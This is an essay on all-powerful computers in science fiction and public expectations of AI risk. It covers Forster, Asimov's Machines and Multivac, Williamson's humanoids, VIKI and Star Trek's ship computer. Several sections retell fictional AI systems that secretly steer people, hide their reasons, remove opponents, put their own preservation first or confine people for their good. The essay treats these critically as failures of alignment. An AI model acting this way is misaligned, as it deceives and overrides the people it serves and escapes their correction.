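# All-powerful computers in science fiction and public expectations of AI risk

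## Where the all-powerful computer of fiction came from

The all-powerful computer, a stock figure of science fiction, is usually a single enormous machine that knows more than any person and answers whatever people ask. In many stories it ends up governing them. Most of the famous examples date from the late 1940s to the mid-1980s, including Isaac Asimov's Multivac, HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in *The Terminator*. People who argue about the dangers of real artificial intelligence (AI) still mention these machines, some to explain a risk and others to mock it.

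A computer of this kind is a superhuman machine, one that exceeds any person's abilities in the matters that count in the story. Often it is also an infallible machine, which the author or the machine itself presents as unable to err. Belief in infallible machines is older than computers. From 1770 until the 1830s, a chess-playing automaton toured Europe and the United States and beat many skilled players, with a human player hidden in the cabinet. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000), a historian's survey, highlights one of Edgar Allan Poe's arguments in his 1836 exposé of the trick. Poe reasoned that the automaton could not be a pure machine because it sometimes lost, and a pure machine would always win.

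### Butler and Forster

The fear that machines will come to rule people also predates the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country with almost no machinery. A magistrate is angered to find the traveller's watch and takes him to a museum of broken steam engines and railway carriages. The traveller learns that four hundred years earlier, the Erewhonians had been far ahead of Victorian England in mechanics. Then a professor wrote a book arguing that machines would supplant the human race. He convinced the country, which destroyed every kind of machine that had been in use for less than 271 years.

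Butler had tried out the professor's argument in an 1863 newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines". The argument is that machines improve much faster than animals and don't tire. Since nobody knows where in nature consciousness begins, it may one day begin in machines. People already work for machines, such as the colliers, coal merchants and ships' crews who spend their lives keeping engines fuelled. Humanity hands over a little more power every day because doing so is useful, and will eventually find itself the inferior race. Another scholar in the novel replies that machines are only extra limbs, but he loses the debate.

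The people in *Erewhon* have lost their machinery and live roughly as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. The traveller keeps remarking on how healthy and handsome they are. The book has no master machine, and the machines in its museum do nothing.

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), humanity has moved underground and lives inside one worldwide Machine. Each person has a small hexagonal room with buttons for food, music, clothing, literature and a hot bath. Screens and speaking-tubes connect Vashti, a lecturer on the history of music, to several thousand acquaintances. When she says she feels unwell, medical apparatus drops on her from the ceiling. People who don't know which button to press look it up in the Book of the Machine, which covers every situation.

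These people have lost their muscles, because officials destroy any infant who looks likely to grow strong. They never touch one another, and Vashti is outraged when an air-ship attendant puts out a hand to stop her falling. Direct experience frightens them, and a lecturer wins applause for advising that ideas should be at least second-hand and preferably tenth-hand. Vashti's son Kuno has to pace up and down a railway platform to recover the meaning of "near" and "far". He then climbs an old ventilation shaft to the surface without a permit, and the Machine's repair equipment, which he describes as long white worms, drags him back down.

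People in Forster's story die because they have lost the knowledge of how the Machine works. Each technician understands one part, nobody understands the whole, and people tend the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". They also begin to pray to it, calling it "omnipotent, eternal". Then the music develops a sighing noise. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, even though the Central Committee does not accept personal complaints. The bath water begins to stink, the beds stop arriving, and the Committee of the Mending Apparatus admits that the Apparatus itself needs mending. When the communication system fails, the silence alone kills thousands of people, who have heard the Machine's hum since birth. Vashti and Kuno die in the ruins, but Kuno has met people living on the surface.

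Franklin describes Forster's Machine as making all the decisions on Earth, but the story is less clear. A human committee threatens Kuno with expulsion and refuses him permission to become a father, and the Machine never speaks or shows any clear sign of thought. Kuno complains that people built the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so. His complaint is about dependence, and it would apply even if the Machine had no mind.

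It is hard to say how far later writers took the idea from Forster. Critics mostly ignored the story for much of the twentieth century, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, and in 1962 the academic K. W. Gransden thought it the most tedious of Forster's stories, but science-fiction magazine authors may well have read it. Either way, Franklin judges that stories of human over-dependence on machines were commonplace by the 1930s.

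### A computer the size of a room

Computers arrived in the 1940s, and they were huge. The US public first heard of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, on 14 February 1946. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, singled out this announcement for its effect on public ideas about computers. In *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, Berkeley (1949) told general readers that the new machines came closer to a thinking brain than anything built before 1940. One machine in the book, Harvard's IBM calculator, was about 50 feet long and 8 feet high and had 22 panels.

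Few people ever saw one of these computers. According to the modern introduction to a reprint of Radio & Television News' *Behind the Giant Brains* (1957), they were at first found only in university laboratories and defence installations. Corporations followed in the 1950s, using them for accounting and sometimes renting out the idle hours. These were mainframes, large central computers shared by many users. Asking one a question was close to consulting an oracle. Ordinary people had to go through specialists, who entered the question and brought back an answer that the person asking had little means of checking.

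For a novelist in 1952, the obvious way to imagine a better computer was to make it bigger. According to Franklin, the gigantic machines of the 1940s and 1950s led writers to imagine colossal ones, and some writers put the computing of a whole society into a single central intelligence. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), a computer holds the real political power, and its name, EPICAC XIV, plays on ENIAC and its commercial successor UNIVAC. Hardly any writers foresaw the microprocessor. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry cites a John Wyndham novel in which people still store programs on punched cards in 2044. The main exception is Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), in which every home has a networked computer with a screen and keyboard.

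The mainframe cannot be the whole explanation, though. Forster's central Machine appeared in 1909. Michael Kurland's *The computer in science fiction* quotes at some length from a 1944 magazine story by Paul MacNamara that features an adding machine more than five storeys tall, and A. E. van Vogt published a novel with a building-sized Games Machine in 1945. Both came out before the public had heard of ENIAC. The real machines made the fictional ones plausible and supplied props (panels, switches, flashing lights) that readers knew from the newspapers.

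Newspapers also supplied the metaphor of the "electronic brain". Yood, a researcher whose work Penn State has described, argues that the phrase helped people understand what a computer was but also made them anxious, since a faster and more efficient brain might take their jobs. The business-machine industry had to run a public-relations campaign against the idea, which included testimony before Congress. William Marchant brought the worry to Broadway in his comedy *The Desk Set*. Mangrum's *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?* recounts how the office women in the play start to fight for their jobs as soon as they learn why the computer man has come. *The Rise and Demise of the Electronic Brain* cites an MGM comedy with Steve McQueen in which a navy computer has a "superhuman memory", and its scientist gives a qualified no when senators ask whether it can think.

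Martin had argued in an earlier article, published in 1993, that the mass media of the 1950s and 1960s misled the public with such metaphors and with technical exaggeration. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, take up that argument but use the word "myth" more neutrally, for a belief that spreads through a culture whether or not it is true. Scientists as well as journalists made exaggerated claims about computers. A history column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, traces artificial intelligence as a research field to the promise that computers would quickly outdo human minds at reasoning.

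### The shortest version

*Answer* (Brown, 1954) presents the idea of an all-powerful computer in about a page. Engineers have linked the computers of all ninety-six billion populated planets in the universe into one machine that holds all the knowledge of all the galaxies. Dwar Ev solders the last connection and throws the switch. His colleague Dwar Reyn then asks the first question, which no single machine could answer: whether there is a God. The machine replies at once, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a clear sky kills him and fuses the switch shut.

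Kurland thinks Brown's story was probably the first of its type, and notes that it circulates as a four-sentence joke. Brown leaves out nearly everything a longer story would need, including a motive for the machine, a history of mistreatment, and a bad instruction from the engineers. He also doesn't explain how the machine's knowledge gives it power. In later fiction, as in Brown's story, the builders often think of the off switch only after they have turned the machine on, and the machine acts before they can use it.

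### Servant, oracle, ruler

Fictional computers often appear as servants, oracles or rulers. A servant carries out people's orders. An oracle answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. A ruler makes the decisions itself and can enforce them.

In many plots, the machine moves from one role to another. Brown's machine is an oracle when it answers its first question, and then it becomes a ruler. Forster's is a servant that people come to obey because they can no longer live without it. The change sometimes turns out well for people. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer called Mike runs the telephones, air, sewage and payrolls of a lunar colony, and then helps the colonists win a revolution.

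### Why the machine turns tyrant

A tyrannical machine is one that governs or confines people against their will, whatever its motive. Most writers who explain the tyranny give one of three causes.

Rules conflict when a machine faces a situation in which it cannot obey all of them. Suppose a computer that runs a dam must never let the reservoir rise above a certain line, and must never release water while anyone is in the valley below. It rains for a month and the villagers will not leave. The computer can satisfy both orders only if the valley is empty, so it sends machines to drag the villagers out and fences the valley off permanently. The best-known case in fiction is HAL 9000, whose makers gave it orders it could not reconcile.

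In literal goal-following, the machine carries out a goal exactly as stated, even when the people who gave it meant something else. There may be only one instruction. For example, a town might tell its computer to end road deaths and find every car and front door locked the next morning. The pattern is far older than computers. In the legend that Kurland retells, the wife of a sixteenth-century rabbi in Prague asks a golem, a clay figure brought to life, to fill two water kegs but forgets to tell it when to stop.

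The remaining cause is malice or a will of the machine's own, meaning that it wants something nobody asked it to want. For example, a power company's computer might start to want more processors and black out a city to run them. Such a machine need not hate anyone, although some fictional machines do. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the military computers of three powers merge and kill all but five people, whom they keep alive to torture forever.

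A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the builders could have done differently. The dam's engineers could have said which order took priority, and the town could have worded its goal more carefully. No wording would have helped the power company, because its computer was not acting on its instructions.

One machine can fit more than one explanation. The robots in Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1949) have an injunction "to serve and obey, and to guard men from harm", and they take away a man's razor because he might cut himself. This looks like literal goal-following, since they guard him far more thoroughly than anyone meant. But the man wanted to shave, and the robots are also supposed to obey him, so their rules also conflict. Forster's Machine fits none of the explanations well, because its users gave away their own competence without any flaw in the instructions or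 wickedness in the machine.

The computers in all of these stories lack what AI researchers call alignment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. It differs from obedience, since the computer that locked the front doors was very badly aligned even though it did exactly what the town told it to do.

### Kinder machines

The tyrannical computer is only one tradition in the genre. Mad artificial brains were common in the early pulp magazines, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also lists many friendlier machines, including those in novels by Frederik Pohl and Algis Budrys in which rule by machine may turn out to be good. In these books, even a central computer that people revolt against often governs more or less benignly. Asimov favoured a machine-run society for decades, and his Multivac is the most famous computer of this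 sort. A list of titles cannot show which tradition is bigger, and researchers have since tried to find out by counting portrayals of AI.

John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935) is an early and odd example. The people of a distant planet build a thinking machine and set it to be as helpful as possible. In Kurland's retelling, it spends about 21,000 years taking over one task after another and doing almost anything they ask, and it realizes that refusing can be a kindness only in the last 78 years of that time. By then nobody understands how the Machine works. The people call it by their word for God and sacrifice young women to make it start up again. The Machine concludes that its help is ruining them and leaves the planet.

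## Asimov's Machines and Multivac: benevolent rule by computer

The Machine in Campbell's story leaves its planet once it decides that its help is doing harm. Isaac Asimov, who sold many of his early stories to Campbell, imagined computers that stay and run the economy, settle elections and judge crimes. For most of his career he wrote about them with obvious sympathy.

Asimov came to the Machines and Multivac through his robot stories. In *The Complete Robot*, he recalled that the robot stories he read as a teenager fell into two classes. In the larger class the robot was a menace, and after a while he couldn't stand those stories. The others, which charmed him, were about lovable robots mistreated by cruel people. On 10 June 1939 he began a story of the lovable kind, about a robot nursemaid, and came to think of robots as industrial products that matter-of-fact engineers would build for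 particular jobs and equip with safety features.

In a comment quoted by Roger Clarke, a writer on information technology, Asimov said he had grown tired of the "hundred-times-told tale" of the robot that turns on its maker. He granted that knowledge has its dangers but did not think people should respond by retreating from it. His own robots would be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He made exceptions, and admitted that "Sally", his story about self-driving cars, has more than a hint of menace.

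The safety features became the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov and Campbell formulated in 1940, according to Clarke. Asimov first listed them in "Runaround" (1942), one of the stories in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In slightly simpler words than his, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
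3. A robot must protect itself, as long as doing so breaks neither of the other two Laws.

### A robot going in circles

In "Runaround", the engineers Powell and Donovan are reopening a mining station on Mercury. The equipment that shields them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends a new robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back. He is running in circles around the pool, and when the engineers catch up with him he quotes Gilbert and Sullivan.

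Powell works out why. Each Law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a push of a certain strength. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so his makers had strengthened the Third Law in him. Donovan had given the order casually, so the push from the Second Law was weak. Volcanic gas seeping out of the ground near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron. The closer Speedy gets, the greater the danger and the harder the Third Law drives him back.

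Powell gives no figures, but a small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength *a*, and the danger pushes it away with strength *b/d*, where *d* is the distance to the pool in metres. The two balance at *d* = *b/a*, which is 300 metres if *a* = 2 and *b* = 600. At 400 metres the push is only 1.5, so the robot moves closer. At 200 metres the push is 3, so it backs off. If it has to come within 120 metres to collect any selenium, it can't carry out the order.

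| Situation (all numbers invented) | *a* | *b* | Balance at *b/a* | Gets the selenium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot, casual order | 2 | 200 | 100 m | Yes |
| Speedy, urgent order | 10 | 600 | 60 m | Yes |
| Speedy, casual order | 2 | 600 | 300 m | No |
| Speedy, casual order, more gas | 2 | 900 | 450 m | No |

With these numbers, neither the casual order nor the stronger Third Law would have caused trouble alone, but together they leave Speedy stuck. The balance distance is the same in every direction, so the places where he can settle form a circle. The model doesn't explain why he keeps running around it. Powell guesses that the deadlock has put half the pathways in Speedy's brain out of order, making him behave like a drunk.

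The engineers first try to drive Speedy away from the pool by having two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind him. The acid gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, which raises *b*, and Speedy retreats towards the engineers, as in the last row of the table. When the gas drifts away, *b* falls and he returns to his old circle. Powell realises that adjusting either rule can only move the point of balance, so he walks into the sunlight, where his suit will protect him for about twenty minutes, and shouts that he is dying. The First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. The First Law had not applied until then because Donovan's order never mentioned that two lives depended on the selenium.

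Speedy, the robot in the first story to spell out the Laws, doesn't follow their order of priority. Orders rank above self-preservation, so he should have gone into the gas and collected the selenium. But his brain weighs the Laws against each other, and a strong Third Law (self-preservation) can offset a weak Second (obedience), which leaves him deadlocked.

One of the older robots also sets off to rescue Powell. Powell wants Speedy to come instead, so he orders the older robot to stay away, but it keeps coming because he is in danger. A robot with a First Law will overrule people for their own good. This is a nuisance on Mercury, but in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov gave the same rule to the computers that run the world economy.

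### How the Machines run the world

The story takes place in 2052. Earth has four Regions, and each has a Machine, a giant robot brain without a body, that plans its economy. The Machines have ended unemployment, shortages and war. Nobody understands them in detail, because mathematicians designed a brain that helped design a more complicated one, and so on for ten steps. People follow the Machines' directions because they expect to be better off.

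Then small things go wrong. World Steel makes twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, a mercury mine in Spain underproduces, and a food plant in China lays off workers. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of output to nearly a tenth. Deseret News (2026), retelling the story, says the Machines "are starting to glitch". Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, fears the same and takes the problem to Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology.

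Byerley has already ruled out two explanations. The director of research at the firm that makes the Machines told him that they correct themselves and cannot make errors. An official told him that nobody can feed them false data, because they reject anything inconsistent with the data they already hold. If someone entered an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, the Machine would not give an answer. Byerley concludes that people must be ignoring the Machines' instructions. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer. Its members include five directors of World Steel and the engineer who was in charge of the canal. Byerley plans to ban the Society and make every executive swear that they do not belong to it.

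Calvin accepts his first two steps and rejects the third. She points out that when an executive disobeys, the Machine treats his disobedience as data and allows for it next time. As an invented example, suppose the right output of steel is 110,000 tons and the director always makes ten per cent more than the Machine tells him to. The Machine tells him to make 100,000 tons, and he makes the right amount by disobeying. So disobedience can't explain the errors either, and Calvin concludes that the Machines are making them on purpose.

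She then looks at who has been harmed by them. The Society's members in World Steel are losing their grip on the industry, and the canal engineer no longer has an important project. Another member, Rama Vrasayana, ran an iodine plant in the East. The Machine let a more efficient plant open in the same city and never warned him to modernise. He went bankrupt and now works as an engineer for his competitor. The Machines are quietly removing from power the people most likely to destroy them.

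The First Law forbids harm to any human being, so Calvin has to explain how the Machines can harm some people. She argues that they work for all humanity, and that for them the Law has become "No Machine may harm humanity", or let it come to harm by doing nothing. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and losing the Machines would disrupt the economy more than anything else. So their first duty is to preserve themselves, which the original three Laws ranked last.

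When Byerley asked a Machine about the steel, it replied that the matter admitted of no explanation. Calvin thinks it withheld the explanation because people would be unhappy if they learned that the Machines were steering them, and the Machines must not make people unhappy.

As she says, this is a guess based on a lifetime's work with robots. It also depends on the Machines being infallible, and the research director who vouches for that admits that no human could check them. An ordinary fault that happened to hurt some members of the Society would look much the same. The official who rules out false data also calls it a great error to think that the Machine knows everything. His example is the cotton trade, where expert buyers grade cotton by touch but can't say how they do it, so there is no data to give a Machine.

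Asimov returned to the enlarged rule in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where the robot Daneel Olivaw places it above the Three Laws of Robotics and calls it the Zeroth Law. A robot may now harm a person if humanity's safety requires it. Another robot, Giskard, acts on this law by letting a plot go ahead that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he believes people will do better if they have to settle other planets. He can't be certain he is right, and the strain destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that the Zeroth Law is very hard to apply, because a robot can see an injury to a person, whereas humanity is an abstraction.

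### Are the Machines tyrants?

Byerley thinks Calvin's theory proves the Society right, since mankind has lost its say in its own future. The Machines remove their opponents from their positions without a hearing and conceal it. Nobody can vote them out, and Calvin says nobody can stop them. She does not know where they are taking people. It might be a farming society with fewer people, complete anarchy, or a rigid caste system, and she thinks it would be better if the Machines did not say which.

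Calvin defends the Machines by saying that they cannot harm anyone "more than minimally", and then only to save a greater number. Vrasayana, for example, still earns a living. Byerley's plan, by contrast, would ban an organisation and bar its members from any responsible job, and he concedes that it means giving up some civil liberties. Calvin also argues that people had no say in their future to lose, because climate, war and economic forces they didn't understand had always decided it.

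That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because droughts harm people regardless of their opinions, and people can organise against a bad economic policy once they know about it. Calvin is also biased. In an earlier story, "Evidence", she tells Byerley that she likes robots considerably better than human beings. In the same conversation she says that the Laws would make a robot ruler incapable of tyranny, and that it would leave office after a decent term. The Machines have no term of office, and in the last lines of "The Evitable Conflict" she calls them inevitable.

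The Machines govern the Society's members against their will, which is a very mild form of tyranny. Their rule over the rest of the world is harder to judge, because those people agreed to take economic advice and have unknowingly acquired a government. Asimov leaves the judgment to his characters. "How horrible!" says Byerley, and Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!"

### Multivac

Asimov began writing about a computer called Multivac in 1955 and used it in more than a dozen stories. He mistakenly thought that UNIVAC, the name of a real computer, meant "one vacuum tube", so he called his own machine Multivac to suggest many. The stories have no consistent history. Multivac is half a mile long in one of them and fills the whole of Washington in another, and Asimov's view of how far people can rely on it changes just as much.

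Multivac is closest to infallible in *The Last Question* (1956), Asimov's favourite among his own stories. In 2061, two drunk technicians bet five dollars on whether anyone can reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe that will eventually put out every star. They ask Multivac, which replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Over the next ten trillion years, people ask a series of more powerful successors the same question and always get the same reply. The stars go out and the last human minds merge with the final computer, AC. It keeps working until it finds the answer, then says, "Let there be light!"

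The computers in this story are never wrong, but only because they don't answer until they have enough data. When a little girl on a spaceship cries about the stars dying, her father asks the ship's computer and gets the usual reply on a printed strip. He destroys the strip and tells his children that the computer has promised to take care of everything when the time comes. He is lying to comfort them, although what he says comes true at the end. AC takes until the end of the universe to find the answer and harms nobody, whereas the machine in Brown's "Answer", published two years earlier, declares itself God in its first sentence and then kills a man.

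In "Franchise" (1955), the computer is infallible in a different sense. Multivac has replaced elections, and nobody can show that its results are wrong because no one counts votes. It already has most of the information it needs, and it chooses one American, Norman Muller, to supply the rest. According to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, Muller answers questions for three hours and can afterwards remember only one, about the price of eggs, which he didn't know. Multivac then decides every race in the country, and the narrator announces that the citizens have exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise".

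The website Asimov Reviews finds in "Franchise" the same "paternalistic attitude" as in "The Evitable Conflict", a belief that well-programmed computers can look after people's future better than people can. That description fits the Machines, but it fits less well with the solemn last line about Muller's franchise, which reads like a joke against Multivac.

Two later stories are more openly critical of rule by computer. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), Multivac holds data on every adult and predicts crimes so that officials can prevent them. It predicts an attempt to destroy Multivac itself. The officials discover that a teenage boy, who went to Multivac for advice, is carrying out the plan on its instructions. One of them asks the computer what it wants, and it answers that it wants to die. Its forecasts are still accurate, but the officials had never considered that it might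 be tired of making them.

In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), Asimov also attacks the computer's accuracy. Three leaders celebrate a victory that everyone credits to Multivac. The chief programmer confesses that he made up much of the data because the real reports were unreliable. The man who interpreted the results says he altered them because the computer was in poor repair. The director, who made the final decisions, trusted none of it and decided by tossing a coin.

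Asimov's *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1975), written for The New York Times, is the fullest treatment of the computer as a ruler. Catastrophes have killed almost everyone. Computers saved the remaining five million people, then merged into a single Multivac, which keeps them in perfect comfort with the help of millions of robots. It is also the only judge. When Simon Hines attacks one of its outlets, it takes away all his work permits for two years. People also need permission to have children. They may say whatever they like, because Multivac regards talk as unimportant and prevents or punishes only acts.

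Ronald Bakst, a designer of mathematical games, gives evidence against Hines, and his friends shun him for it. Noreen, his companion of five years, tells him that people now live "worthlessly", doing work that doesn't matter. He reminds her how long, safe and happy their lives are, but he is planning to destroy Multivac. He has proved that any network of its kind has at least one point where breaking a single connection makes the whole network fail, and he has spent years earning the trust he needs to get near it.

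To distract Multivac, Bakst gives it a problem about the probabilities of gene combinations and suggests using the answer to breed a more contented humanity. Multivac's ethics allow nothing to stand in the way of human happiness, and it reasons that nothing would make people happier than accepting Multivac. So it puts most of its capacity into the problem and stops paying attention to Bakst. He pulls apart the vital joint and tells the images of fourteen other rebels, who were accusing him of betrayal moments before, that they are free. They don't reply, and the story ends with him asking, "Isn't that what you want?"

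Multivac calculates perfectly well here, but it misjudges a man who has flattered it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the story as satirical and as questioning whether such a rebellion would be desirable or necessary. The silence at the end supports that reading. But the breeding plan gives the rebels a much better case than the Society for Humanity had, since a population bred to be content would never object to anything again.

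### "With Folded Hands" and VIKI

Jack Williamson had already taken that idea to its conclusion in "With Folded Hands". Astounding Science Fiction published the story in 1947, three years before it printed "The Evitable Conflict", and Campbell edited both. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids, passes a shop that wasn't there the week before. It is staffed by humanoids, small, graceful black robots that know his name. Their rule is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, as it is for the robots in Williamson's later novel *The Humanoids*. One of them tells Underhill that they have eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets, offers his wife a free trial, and says it is time to discuss closing his business.

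The humanoids keep their promise. They do all the work, lock away knives and tools because people might hurt themselves, and fit doors that only a humanoid can open. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented them after a war to stop people from killing each other. He tries to destroy the central brain that controls them, which is light-years away, and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that he only imagined inventing them. Underhill sees what happens to unhappy people, so he tells a humanoid that he feels fine.

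Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* observes that Williamson's one sentence makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws, except self-preservation. William Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, places the story in a kind of dialogue among science-fiction writers, who comment on one another's work. Both sets of rules forbid harm, but neither counts a loss of freedom as harm.

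Williamson's humanoids resemble the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" even more closely. Both treat unhappiness as a harm they must prevent. The Machines prevent it by keeping a secret, and the humanoids by surgery. The humanoids' victims are perfectly well off by the only measure the humanoids use. Asimov never explains why his Machines would stop at secrecy if surgery worked better.

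The film *I, Robot* (2004) borrows its title, the Three Laws and several names from Asimov, but most of the plot is new. VIKI, the central computer of a robot company, controls the latest household robots through a network link. It observes that people fight wars and poison their planet, and concludes that they can't be trusted with their own survival. It has the robots confine people to their homes and attack those who resist. VIKI insists that it is obeying the Laws, and that protecting humanity means sacrificing some people and some freedom.

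Like Calvin, VIKI extends the rule from "a human being" to "humanity", but VIKI is willing to kill. Calvin says that the Machines can do only minimal harm to individuals, but a ban on harming humanity doesn't imply that limit, and VIKI's reading of the enlarged rule is at least as natural as Calvin's. The film turns Asimov's safety features into the motive for the kind of uprising he had been tired of reading about. Sonny, a robot whose maker enabled him to disobey the Three Laws, helps destroy VIKI.

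## Star Trek's ship computer: the obedient and reliable machine

Unlike Multivac and the Machines, which both end up governing people, the starship Enterprise's computer in the television series *Star Trek* (1966–69) never tries to govern anyone. It knows about as much as they do and helps keep its crew alive. Crew members can talk to it from any room on the ship. It has no name (Fortune, 2019), and the actress Majel Barrett voices it. It answers questions, carries out orders and keeps the ship's log, then stays silent until someone makes another request.

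In a typical exchange from the episode "Mirror, Mirror" (1967), Captain Kirk asks the computer whether an ion storm could have opened a brief contact with a parallel universe, whether people in the transporter beam at that moment could have swapped places with their counterparts, and whether the ship's power could reproduce the effect. The computer answers "Affirmative" each time. Noessel and Shedroff, in *Make It So*, a book about science fiction interfaces, point out that Kirk is using the computer as a reference, even though the scene suggests that nobody has asked these questions before and that the computer has to model the possibilities on the spot.

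In the episode "Mirror, Mirror", Kirk swaps places with his counterpart from a parallel universe, where the Enterprise serves a brutal empire whose officers win promotion by murder. The ship's computer helps Kirk because his voice matches its captain's. It has no aims of its own, so it works as well for him as it did for the empire.

The writers treated a chattier computer as a fault. In "Tomorrow Is Yesterday" (1967), technicians on a planet run by women decide that the Enterprise's computer lacks a personality and give it one. It starts calling Kirk "dear", which infuriates him. His science officer, Spock, reports that removing the personality would take at least three weeks at a starbase.

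*Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94) takes place about a century later, on a new Enterprise. Its crew also control by voice the lifts, the replicators that make their food, and the holodeck, a room that can simulate any place. This computer handles vague requests better. According to *Star Trek Search*, a web page on searching for half-remembered things, it can often interpret garbled or partial commands, and it uses earlier commands to interpret later ones. In the page's example, from "Schisms" (1992), several crew members with partial memory loss recall little more than a table. The computer has about five thousand kinds of table on file. The crew correct its first attempt one feature at a time until they recognise the table where someone has been experimenting on them.

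The essay *Star Trek (1966-69)* calls the original ship's computer "the very definition of a mainframe", though anyone can question it without going through a specialist. The essay also describes it as "calm technology", a term Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown used in 1996 for technology that stays in the background and needs attention only when something has gone wrong. When a computer in the series goes wrong, the essay attributes the fault to the people who made it. Even M-5, a murderous experimental computer in a later episode, got its instability from its inventor.

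The whole crew relies on records in one shared mainframe, so a person who can alter them can mislead everyone aboard at once. The crew rarely have reason to notice this weakness.

### "Court Martial"

"Court Martial" first aired on 2 February 1967. During an ion storm, Kirk has to jettison a pod attached to the hull while the records officer, Ben Finney, is apparently still inside. Kirk swears that he waited until the ship was on red alert and gave Finney more time than was safe. According to the episode guide *Court-Martial*, the computer's log shows him jettisoning the pod during yellow alert, when the ship was in no real danger. Kirk and Finney had fallen out years before, so Kirk seems to have had a motive.

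Commodore Stone, who commands the starbase where the ship is docked, offers to bury the matter if Kirk accepts a permanent job on the ground. Kirk refuses and demands a trial. The prosecutor asks Spock whether he knows of any malfunction in the computer. Spock doesn't, but he says the computer is inaccurate anyway, because he knows the captain. He compares this to knowing that a hammer will fall when he lets go of it. The prosecutor then plays the visual log, which shows Kirk's finger pressing the button too early. Kirk can only say that it didn't happen that way.

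The court is weighing Kirk's character against the computer's log, and the result depends on how often the log is false. To use invented numbers, if one in a thousand captains in Kirk's position would panic and jettison the pod early, a million such captains would include 1,000 guilty ones. If the log falsely incriminates one innocent captain in ten thousand, about 100 innocent captains would also have damning logs, so a captain with a damning log would be guilty ten times out of eleven. But if people with grudges can tamper with the log, and it falsely incriminates one innocent captain in a hundred, about 10,000 innocent captains would have damning logs, and ten out of eleven captains with such logs would be innocent. If the log could never be false, Spock's knowledge of Kirk would make no difference.

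Spock has surveyed the computer and found nothing wrong with it. He tells the ship's doctor, McCoy, that its report of the captain's guilt must therefore be infallible, but that he could not accept this. So he tests the computer by playing chess against it. He wrote the chess program himself a few months earlier and should not be able to do better than a draw, but he wins five games. He concludes that someone has changed the computer's programming. Only Spock, Kirk and Finney had the skill to do it.

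The survey could only have detected a malfunction, and the computer was working perfectly on altered contents. Spock had no independent record of the storm to check it against, but he knew how well it should play chess. His inference is weak because editing one recording on a real computer would not normally change the chess program. Spock might then have drawn every game and had no evidence of tampering. The writers assume that the programming and the records are so closely connected that changing one damages the other.

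Kirk's lawyer, Samuel Cogley, distrusts computers and works from printed books. He demands that the court move to the Enterprise, arguing that an accused man has the right to confront the witnesses against him and that the main witness is a machine. He warns the court that it is about to place the machine above human beings. On the nearly empty ship, Spock has the computer amplify every heartbeat. After he and McCoy account for everyone they know is aboard, one heartbeat remains, and it is Finney's. Finney faked his death and altered the log, and as TrekToday recounts, he has sabotaged the engines to punish Kirk for reporting a mistake that held back Finney's career.

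The blog Great Books Guy (2022) takes the moral to be that machines are mere tools, which malicious people can edit. The episode supports this reading, but it also portrays the computer quite favorably. Immediately after learning that someone tampered with the computer, the court relies on its ability to detect heartbeats to find the culprit. Kirk can check this evidence by looking for the man whose heartbeat it detected, whereas nobody could go back to the storm to check the log. Cogley's speech is about human dignity, but a second copy of the log, kept out of the records officer's reach, would have quickly cleared Kirk.

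In "Remember Me" (1990), an episode of *The Next Generation*, a person's memory again conflicts with the computer's records. People keep vanishing from the ship, and only the doctor, Beverly Crusher, remembers them. The computer has no record that they ever existed, and eventually tells her that she has always been the only member of the crew. An accident has trapped Crusher in a tiny universe shaped by her own thoughts, and the computer, which nobody has tampered with this time, is describing that universe correctly. When she asks it about the nature of the universe, it replies that it is a spheroid region 705 metres across. She trusts her memory over the crew records, but she believes this answer, and it helps her work out where she is.

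### Counting the conversations

In a 2021 study, Benett Axtell, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and her supervisor Cosmin Munteanu examined how people on *The Next Generation* talk to computers. *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, a University of Toronto article about the study, takes its title from Captain Picard's usual order to the replicator. Axtell read 69,355 lines of dialogue in transcripts of the series and found 1,372 exchanges with the ship's computers, about eight an episode. She sorted them into commands, questions, statements, passwords, comments, conversation, and "wake-up" words, which get the computer's attention.

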